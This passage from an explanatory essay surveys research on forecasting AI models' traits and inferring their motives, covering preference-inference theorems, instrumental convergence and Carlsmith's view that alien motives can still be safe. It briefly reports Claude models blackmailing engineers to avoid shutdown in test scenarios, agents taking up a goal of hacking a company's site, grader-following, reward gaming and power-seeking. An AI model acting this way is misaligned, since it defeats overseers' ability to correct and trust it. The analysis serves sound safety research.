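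The result for the average side effect was good because almost any fine-tuning changed a model in certain ways, whatever the trait, and one of the models drifted back towards its base model. Side effects also depended on the training method, and those from fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning for the same trait correlated at only 0.42. Hunter and colleagues note that the persona selection model doesn't explain this difference. Their study covers fairly small models and one run for each combination, so the exact figures may not hold for larger systems.

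A model's performance on the task it trains on is easier to forecast. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) combined a description of the data with measurements from a short trial run, and predicted final performance across more than 1,300 runs better than existing methods. Chance limits even these forecasts because, as *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction* (2026) points out, identical set-ups can produce substantially different results.

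More information doesn't always improve a forecast. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) asked language models to predict how the loss would fall during training. On one group of runs, Claude Opus 5 did reasonably well when given only the loss curve so far. When also told that the training data would be repeated several times, it expected the model being trained to memorise the data, and typically predicted 2.7 times the actual improvement.

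### What can be predicted, and how far out

These results can be sorted by how far the forecast reaches beyond the training data.

| What somebody wants to predict | Best method so far | Distance from the training data | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a model learns the habit in its examples | Reading the examples | The same kind of task | Usually right |
| How well it will do the task | A short trial run, as in *TuneAhead* | The same kind of task | Good, within the limits of chance |
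| Whether a named trait will grow | A persona-vector score | Ordinary conversation | Good in reported tests |
| Side effects on other named traits | The same training on another model | Questions about other traits | Moderate to good |
| How an AI acts in a dilemma | A theory of what shapes its character | New scenarios of a similar kind | Right about direction, often wrong about size |
| How it acts as an agent | The same theory | Realistic tasks | Mixed: Kutasov and colleagues succeeded, OpenAI did not |
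| Whether a teacher's hidden trait passes on | Knowing whether teacher and student share a starting point | No visible connection | Right about where the risk is greatest |
| A trait or trigger that nobody has named | None | Anywhere | People discover it afterwards |

Reading the data, the method closest to ordinary intuition, works only for the first of these. The more successful methods further down the table measure something about the particular model, or about one like it. But they reveal only the traits that somebody decides to test. Betley and colleagues found that models trained on old bird names behaved in other contexts as if they were in the nineteenth century. They would have missed this, however many models they trained, if they had asked only about birds.

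## When human analogies are a sound guide to a machine's motives

Forecasters have to guess which traits to test for. They usually treat the machine as a person and ask what somebody who behaved like that would want. This mostly works when we do it with one another because we assume a lot beyond the behaviour we see, but those assumptions may not be true of a machine.

### Why behaviour doesn't settle motives

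Suppose an aunt loses every game of draughts to her small nephew. She may want him to win and be skilled enough to lose on purpose, she may want to win but play terribly, or she may have no goal and move the pieces out of habit. All three explanations fit every game, though most people would immediately pick the first.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem arises for every agent. They describe an agent by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The agent's policy π is what it does in every possible situation. Any pair for which p(R) = π explains the policy, and every policy has at least three such pairs.

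| Planner | Reward | Why the pair produces the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the highest-scoring action | R: 1 for what the agent actually does, 0 for anything else | The actual action scores highest |
| Anti-rational: takes the lowest-scoring action | −R: −1 for what the agent actually does, 0 for anything else | The actual action scores lowest |
| Indifferent: does the same thing whatever the reward | 0 for everything | The reward plays no part |

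Watching the aunt in more games doesn't settle what she wants. If she beats every stranger, her record also fits someone who wants to lose to strangers and beat her nephew but fails at both, even though most of us would take it as confirmation that she lets him win. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the entire policy, so there is nothing left to observe.

The natural reply is that such an explanation is absurdly complicated. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and on that measure the odd explanations are among the simplest. Anyone who has an explanation can work out the policy from it, so no explanation can be much shorter than the policy's own shortest program. The three pairs in the table are just the policy plus a few lines of code. (Somebody could design a programming language in which the right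 explanation came out shortest, but only by building the answer into it.)

The explanation we would call right must also include where and how far the agent falls short of its aims. In one experiment, digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would need a huge number of such facts. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this last step but don't prove it. They show, however, that reversing both the planner and the reward in the right explanation adds almost nothing to its length, so we can't use simplicity even to determine whether somebody loves a thing or hates it.

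*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about this result, compares the competing explanations to two scientific theories that make identical predictions. No data can favour either theory, and either will do for making predictions. Likewise, a forecaster who knew the aunt's complete policy could use either explanation. But real forecasters know only part of a machine's policy, and developers keep making machines more capable. If the aunt takes lessons, she will start winning if that was her aim all along, but will lose more convincingly if she wanted her nephew to win. The choice of explanation therefore matters for predicting what a machine will do once it gets better at getting what it wants.

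### What people add

The theorem applies to human observers too. People often agree about one another's aims and mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They call these "normative assumptions" because the assumptions concern which aims are likely and what counts as acting sensibly.

Our habit of explaining machines by human analogy probably comes from theory of mind, our ability to work out what others believe and want. People have similar minds, so each of us can use our own as a rough model of somebody else's, and the other person would usually agree with the result. This agreement has limits, since one study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. We also do this with things that have no mind, which is why people talk about a vindictive printer or a nervous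 stock market. If we relied on the habit less, we would make fewer mistakes about such things, but we would misunderstand other people more often.

An outsider without a mind like ours could perhaps learn to attribute motives from thousands of cases with labels such as "she wants a walk" or "he wants to be liked". Its categories would presumably match ours in ordinary cases, but people would have to write the labels, so it would learn our shared assumptions from them. Nobody has such a collection for machines, except for the few systems that researchers have deliberately trained to have a particular aim.

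Experiments on machines' motives depend on similar assumptions. Højmark and colleagues concluded that o3 had come to follow its grader because its choices changed with its beliefs about what the grader rewarded. This inference makes sense if the model acts more or less rationally on its beliefs. That is reasonable to assume, but the experiment could not establish it. Looking inside the network would help, but we would still have to decide which parts of it count as the aim and which as the means of pursuing it.

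### What a forecaster can still infer

Another approach is to openly treat a system as if it had beliefs and goals, and judge that description by how well it predicts what the system does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. For example, a bear hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce, and someone who describes it that way can make a fair guess about what bears will do as the climate warms.

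In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) answers the common objection that software has no goals and that the goal belongs to whoever runs it. He accepts this for calculators but not for AI agents. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, hundreds of agents adopted the goal of hacking the company's site, and they got that goal from another AI agent, not from a person. Levine wants mathematicians to define "goal" and "belief" precisely enough for researchers to measure them in a machine, or to find that it has none.

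In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much an observer can predict by taking the stance. They assume that an AI always chooses what it expects to score best, and that it has learned the true effects of its choices in the environment where people watched it. They then ask which choices an observer can rule out in a new environment.

In their example, an AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure. All of these patients recover with A, and half of them recover with B. The AI must now treat people who also take a second drug, which gives everybody that same blood pressure. The results are known for the 40% who would have that blood pressure anyway. Nobody has seen what either treatment does at that blood pressure for the other 60%, so the AI may expect anything. Its estimate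 of the overall recovery rate could be anywhere from 40% to 100% for A, and from 20% to 80% for B. It could therefore estimate A's advantage at anywhere from −40 to +80 percentage points, and watching it in training, for however long, would not reveal which treatment it will choose.

The general condition for ruling out B in a case like this is

a − b > 1 − s

where s is the share of training patients who already had the new blood pressure, and a and b are the shares of all patients who both had it and recovered, under A and B respectively. Here a − b is 0.2 and 1 − s is 0.6, so the condition fails. At the same recovery rates it would hold once s exceeded two thirds. A forecast about a new situation is therefore safer the more of that situation the machine has already met.

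Bellot and colleagues also relaxed their assumptions one at a time. The table gives the smallest advantage the AI could assign to each treatment, on a scale from −1 to 1. An observer can rule out a treatment only if the other's smallest advantage is above zero.

| Assumption | A over B | B over A |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's beliefs about the training patients are exactly right | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| Those beliefs may be wrong by up to 10 percentage points | −0.55 | −0.88 |
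| The AI pursues its own measure of health, which counts at least 90% of healthy patients as healthy | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Instead of taking the drug, the new patients are older, and 90% of them have the blood pressure in question | −0.55 | −1 |
| Something about the patients has changed, but nobody knows how | −1 | −1 |

The third row matters most for motives because training often produces a goal that only resembles the intended one. If the two goals are closely related, the forecast gets somewhat worse. If they are unrelated, the AI's behaviour in training gives no information about its choices elsewhere.

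Some questions about motives remain open even under the strongest assumptions. For example, we can never conclude from the AI's behaviour that it regards its own decisions as unfair, in the sense that it thinks a patient would have fared differently as a member of another group. Its behaviour does, however, put some limits on how much harm it believes it is doing.

Watching the machine in several environments narrows the range of possible choices, as does knowing how it represents causes and effects. But all these bounds assume that the machine competently pursues a goal related to the one people measured, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour can't establish this.

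### Bostrom's three routes

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests ways to predict a machine's behaviour without assuming that its mind resembles ours. He pictures a space of all possible minds in which human minds form a small, tight cluster. The political thinker Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us only because we compare people with other people. An intelligent creature from another planet would probably resemble us more than an AI would, since evolution would have given it reasons to care about food, injury or its young. An AI might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

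Bostrom's three routes to prediction are these:

1. **Design.** If the designers can give a machine the goal they choose, we can predict that it will pursue that goal.
2. **Inheritance.** If engineers make a machine by copying a human brain in detail, it may keep that person's motives, although the copying or later improvements could corrupt them.
3. **Convergent instrumental reasons.** Some things are useful for almost any goal, such as continuing to exist and keeping the goal unchanged. A capable agent will probably seek them whatever it ultimately wants.

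The first route suits programs whose goals people write by hand, such as older chess engines. Developers of learning machines can't rely on it, as shown by the agent that ran past its coin.

The second has turned out more useful, in a looser form, than Bostrom had reason to expect. Language models don't copy a brain, but they learn from what people have written. He thought it would be easier to build an AI that counted sand than one with human-like values. With language models, pre-training produced a character that at least seems human with almost no extra work, while giving a network one exact goal is still hard.

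Bostrom develops the third route furthest. It is attractive because it should work better for more intelligent machines. It lets us predict a machine's means but not its ends, and he lists exceptions. An agent might change its own goals to win the trust of partners, for example, or drop part of a goal that isn't worth the resources needed to store it. A program that can copy itself might not care whether any particular copy survives. He also avoids calling these tendencies "drives", because an agent can have them without feeling an urge, just as people fill in tax returns only because it serves their other purposes.

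Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, objects that models of rational agents are anthropomorphic too, because people invented them as idealised descriptions of human actors. Animals descend from individuals that had to survive to reproduce, and AI systems have no such history. His objection is strongest for systems that answer one question and stop. For an agent that pursues a distant goal over weeks, predicting behaviour from a rational-agent model is probably the best of the three routes, even if the model began as a description of people.

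The second and third routes can be hard to tell apart. When Claude models blackmailed engineers to avoid shutdown in fictional test scenarios, they may have been protecting their ability to reach a goal, or they may have been playing a cornered character from a thriller. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by telling the model that its replacement will pursue the same goal equally well. This would remove most of the instrumental reason to resist, but the character would still fear being shut down.

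### Minds that share a context

Some alignment researchers describe a dilemma. An idea's practical meaning depends on the rest of the mind that holds it. We can guess the next few moves of a colleague looking for a coffee cup because a cup means much the same to us, and we would search in the same places. If a machine as able as a person works inside much as we do, we can understand it in this way. But such a machine would also be easy to speed up, enlarge and copy, so its abilities might soon far exceed ours. If it works differently, we can rely only on our familiarity with its past behaviour, which tends to fail when the machine starts to use its abilities in new kinds of situation.

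The second half of the dilemma matches the last row of the table above, where observers could not rule anything out because the change was unspecified. This should worry us most with machines that regularly face new situations in their work, such as agents that do open-ended research. Familiarity with a machine may be enough if it does the same job in the same surroundings.

There are two ways around the dilemma. Some activities constrain anyone who takes part in them, so we can check a proof without knowing anything about the mind that produced it. People can also study an unfamiliar mechanism until they understand it explicitly, as Gurnee and colleagues did for line breaks, but that took a research team a lot of work for one small skill. The dilemma's defenders allow for such understanding but expect it to come slowly, because people can't check it against anything in themselves.

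### Harder to read than animals

Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, argues that we will share much less context with machines than we do with animals. He begins with Thomas Nagel's point that nobody can imagine what it is like to be a bat. Yet we aren't puzzled when a bee stings somebody who swats at it, because we also fight back when attacked. Animals share much of our biology and many of our needs and dangers. An artificial agent with general intelligence may have no kin and nothing to fear from poison, might not age as we do, and could copy its mind. Minai concludes that such agents will be far harder to understand than any animal.

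Shared biology helps less than this suggests. It didn't stop biologists from thinking that earthworms relied on shape when they were relying on taste. Language models lack that biology but, unlike bees, have learned from millions of novels. Minai calls this second-hand "book learning", which is a fair description of what the models know about the physical world but a less convincing reason to think we can't follow what they say and do. His argument is much more convincing for machines that learn mostly through their own sensors and go on learning after release, as a future version of the warehouse robot might.

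Minai would make machines more like animals, in both their drives and how they process information, so that we could understand them more easily. He would also teach them values in stages from the beginning, as we teach children. He compares the current method, which adds values after pre-training, to civilising an adult who was raised by wolves. Tice and colleagues' experiments give some support to early teaching, since models whose pre-training included text about well-behaved AIs made fewer bad choices.

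Giving machines animal drives has a drawback that Minai doesn't weigh. He puts self-preservation at the root of the drives that any such agent needs. A machine that wanted to live would be easier to understand, but partly because it would have its own reason to resist being switched off. Minai does not hope for perfect safety. He thinks people should expect about as much from these agents as they do from well-behaved people and trained animals.

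### Neither a person nor a lawnmower

People who give up human analogies may replace them with analogies to other machines. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats both as the same mistake of assuming that a mind must work like a human mind if it works at all. Some people who make this mistake see that a machine is clever and expect it to have human feelings, while others see that it has no human feelings and expect it to be stupid.

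Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, said in 1989 that no machine would ever beat him, because chess takes intuition and imagination. In 1996 the IBM computer Deep Blue sacrificed a pawn against him for long-term advantages that he thought no computer could see, and he called it "a wonderful and extremely human move". He was right that Deep Blue had no intuition about pawns, but it searched so far ahead, along so many lines of play, that the long-term advantages affected its choice. Kasparov won that match and lost the rematch a year later.

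Yudkowsky and Soares reject both kinds of argument even when the conclusion would suit them. They don't think AIs will turn on us out of resentment at unpaid work, because resentment depends on particular machinery in human brains. They also don't think an AI will destroy us by blindly carrying on with a task, like a runaway lawnmower. They think a machine clever enough to be dangerous would know what its makers had meant, and they worry that it wouldn't care.

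The main example of the human error in *Taking the AI's Perspective* is a proposal by Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks. He suggested building an AI whose only aim was to find simple explanations for everything it observed. Good science is often simple, and so is much that we find beautiful. Since people produce both science and art, he expected such an AI to find us interesting and want to protect us.

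Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the AI could satisfy its aim far better without us. It could build devices that each turn a short secret number into a long stream of apparently random data, and then reveal the number. Revealing each number would give a very simple explanation for a complicated observation, and the AI could do this thousands or millions of times in the time a conversation with a person would take. This would seem hollow to us, but avoiding hollowness is not part of the AI's aim. They think Schmidhuber noticed one pleasant way to satisfy the aim and never asked how to satisfy it even more.

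In the late 1970s Michael Wade and his colleagues bred beetles under conditions that favoured groups whose numbers grew slowly. Some lines laid fewer eggs, some took longer to grow up, and some became cannibals that ate larvae. None learned to eat less, which is what a person might have hoped for.

An easy way to predict a machine's behaviour is to ask how it could get even more of what it is after. This has worked on real machines, and anyone who had asked it about the scoring rules in Crafter might have foreseen that the agent would walk into lava. But the test assumes that we know the machine's aim and that the machine pursues it single-mindedly, so it suits hand-written scores and strong optimisers. It is a poor guide to a chat assistant with many loosely held tendencies. If such an assistant flatters its users, we wouldn't expect it to try to maximise the amount of flattery in the world.

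### The character and the network

Marks and colleagues defend using human analogies for the Assistant, the character whose replies a language model writes. But they write that attributing beliefs, goals or values to the network itself "may be fraught".

Human analogies can predict some traits of a model's character that its training seems unlikely to have encouraged. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning appeared to get worse at the same time. Panic doesn't help a player win at Pokémon, so it is hard to see why training would reward it. But somebody who thought of the model as a flustered human player would have expected both the panic and the bad decisions.

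Yudkowsky and Soares are right in their first example that we can't assume a machine is resentful merely because it is intelligent. But language models can play resentful characters, so the Assistant could still have a grievance about unpaid work. Whether it does depends on which character post-training has selected, and a developer can test for that.

The human analogy deserves the most trust when an assistant is having the kind of conversation that people also have. It deserves less after long reinforcement learning on tasks that no person does, and very little for inputs such as the strings of gibberish that make some models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. Marks and colleagues themselves don't recommend the analogy for the network's behaviour when it isn't playing a character.

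### Alien motives that are still safe

Everyone discussed so far treats strange motives as dangerous, or at least as harder to predict. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025), Carlsmith asks how strange a machine's motives can be before people have to worry.

Carlsmith's answer depends on what the machine is for. An AI trusted to shape the entire future with no further correction would need almost exactly the right values, since something so powerful could ruin the result by pursuing a small error to the limit. But nobody has to build such an AI. Carlsmith would settle for one that follows instructions and turns down any chance to seize power, and he thinks it could do so even if its motives were fairly alien.

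The difference is whether a motive concerns outcomes or actions. Somebody who refuses to lie considers whether each thing they might say is a lie. They would refuse to tell one today even if that meant telling five tomorrow, because they aren't trying to minimise the number of lies in the world. An AI that treated grabs for power this way would reject each one, whatever its long-term goals.

Such a refusal doesn't have to depend on a human concept. Carlsmith imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs in some other cases. If the first AI is safe because it won't lie to gain power, the second is safe too, as long as the two concepts also match in the dangerous situations it actually meets. We can likewise trust two honest people to keep accounts even if they disagree about far-fetched cases.

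His example is image classifiers, which can confuse pictures that no person would confuse but are reliable enough for many uses, even on photographs unlike those they learned from. He suspects that recognising a forbidden action is more like recognising a cat than like creating the most cat-like image possible. A slightly wrong concept of a cat is good enough for recognising cats, but using it to create that image may give a bizarre result.

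Carlsmith calls a motive "human-like" if it is built from human concepts, so a machine that wanted only paperclips, as humans understand the word, would have a human-like motive. Human-like and alien motives can therefore each be disastrous or harmless.

Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares mostly show that an AI's motives won't generalise perfectly, when they need to show that the failures will be catastrophic. He thinks nobody has properly argued that a small error in an AI's grounds for refusal would lead it to seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would constantly be in situations unlike its training, simply because it would have more options. Carlsmith answers that developers might increase an AI's abilities only in settings where it has no opportunity to do harm, then test it thoroughly before giving it such an opportunity.

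Carlsmith discusses a weak point in the argument. An AI that works hard towards a distant outcome will keep looking for plans that its refusals don't cover. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is dishonest but fits the AI's concept of honesty. If the AI considers a single ordinary plan, the risk is tiny. If it searches a million plans for the most profitable, about a hundred dishonest ones will get through, and because dishonest plans are often more profitable, it may well choose one of them. The search makes the task less like recognising cats and more like creating the most cat-like image. Carlsmith notes that this problem would remain even if the AI's scruples were perfectly human, because a sufficiently powerful agent might find a way to take over without violating any of them.

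The refusals must also be strong enough that the AI won't override them when enough is at stake, but not so strong that it is too timid to be useful. They may stop working if the AI comes to describe the world in terms to which its old concept of lying doesn't apply. Carlsmith says he is also very worried that the AI might behave well only until it had a real opportunity to misbehave. Alien motives make each of these problems harder.

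His case is therefore strongest for AIs of intermediate ability, which have few routes to power and whose work people can still check. He hopes that such systems, if they follow instructions about as reliably as current ones, could do much of the research needed to make their successors safe. He shares Yudkowsky and Soares's alarm about anything much more capable. He writes that if machine learning produces alien motives by default, "this is an extremely scary situation", and he wants researchers to use the intermediate systems to find another way to build the more capable ones.
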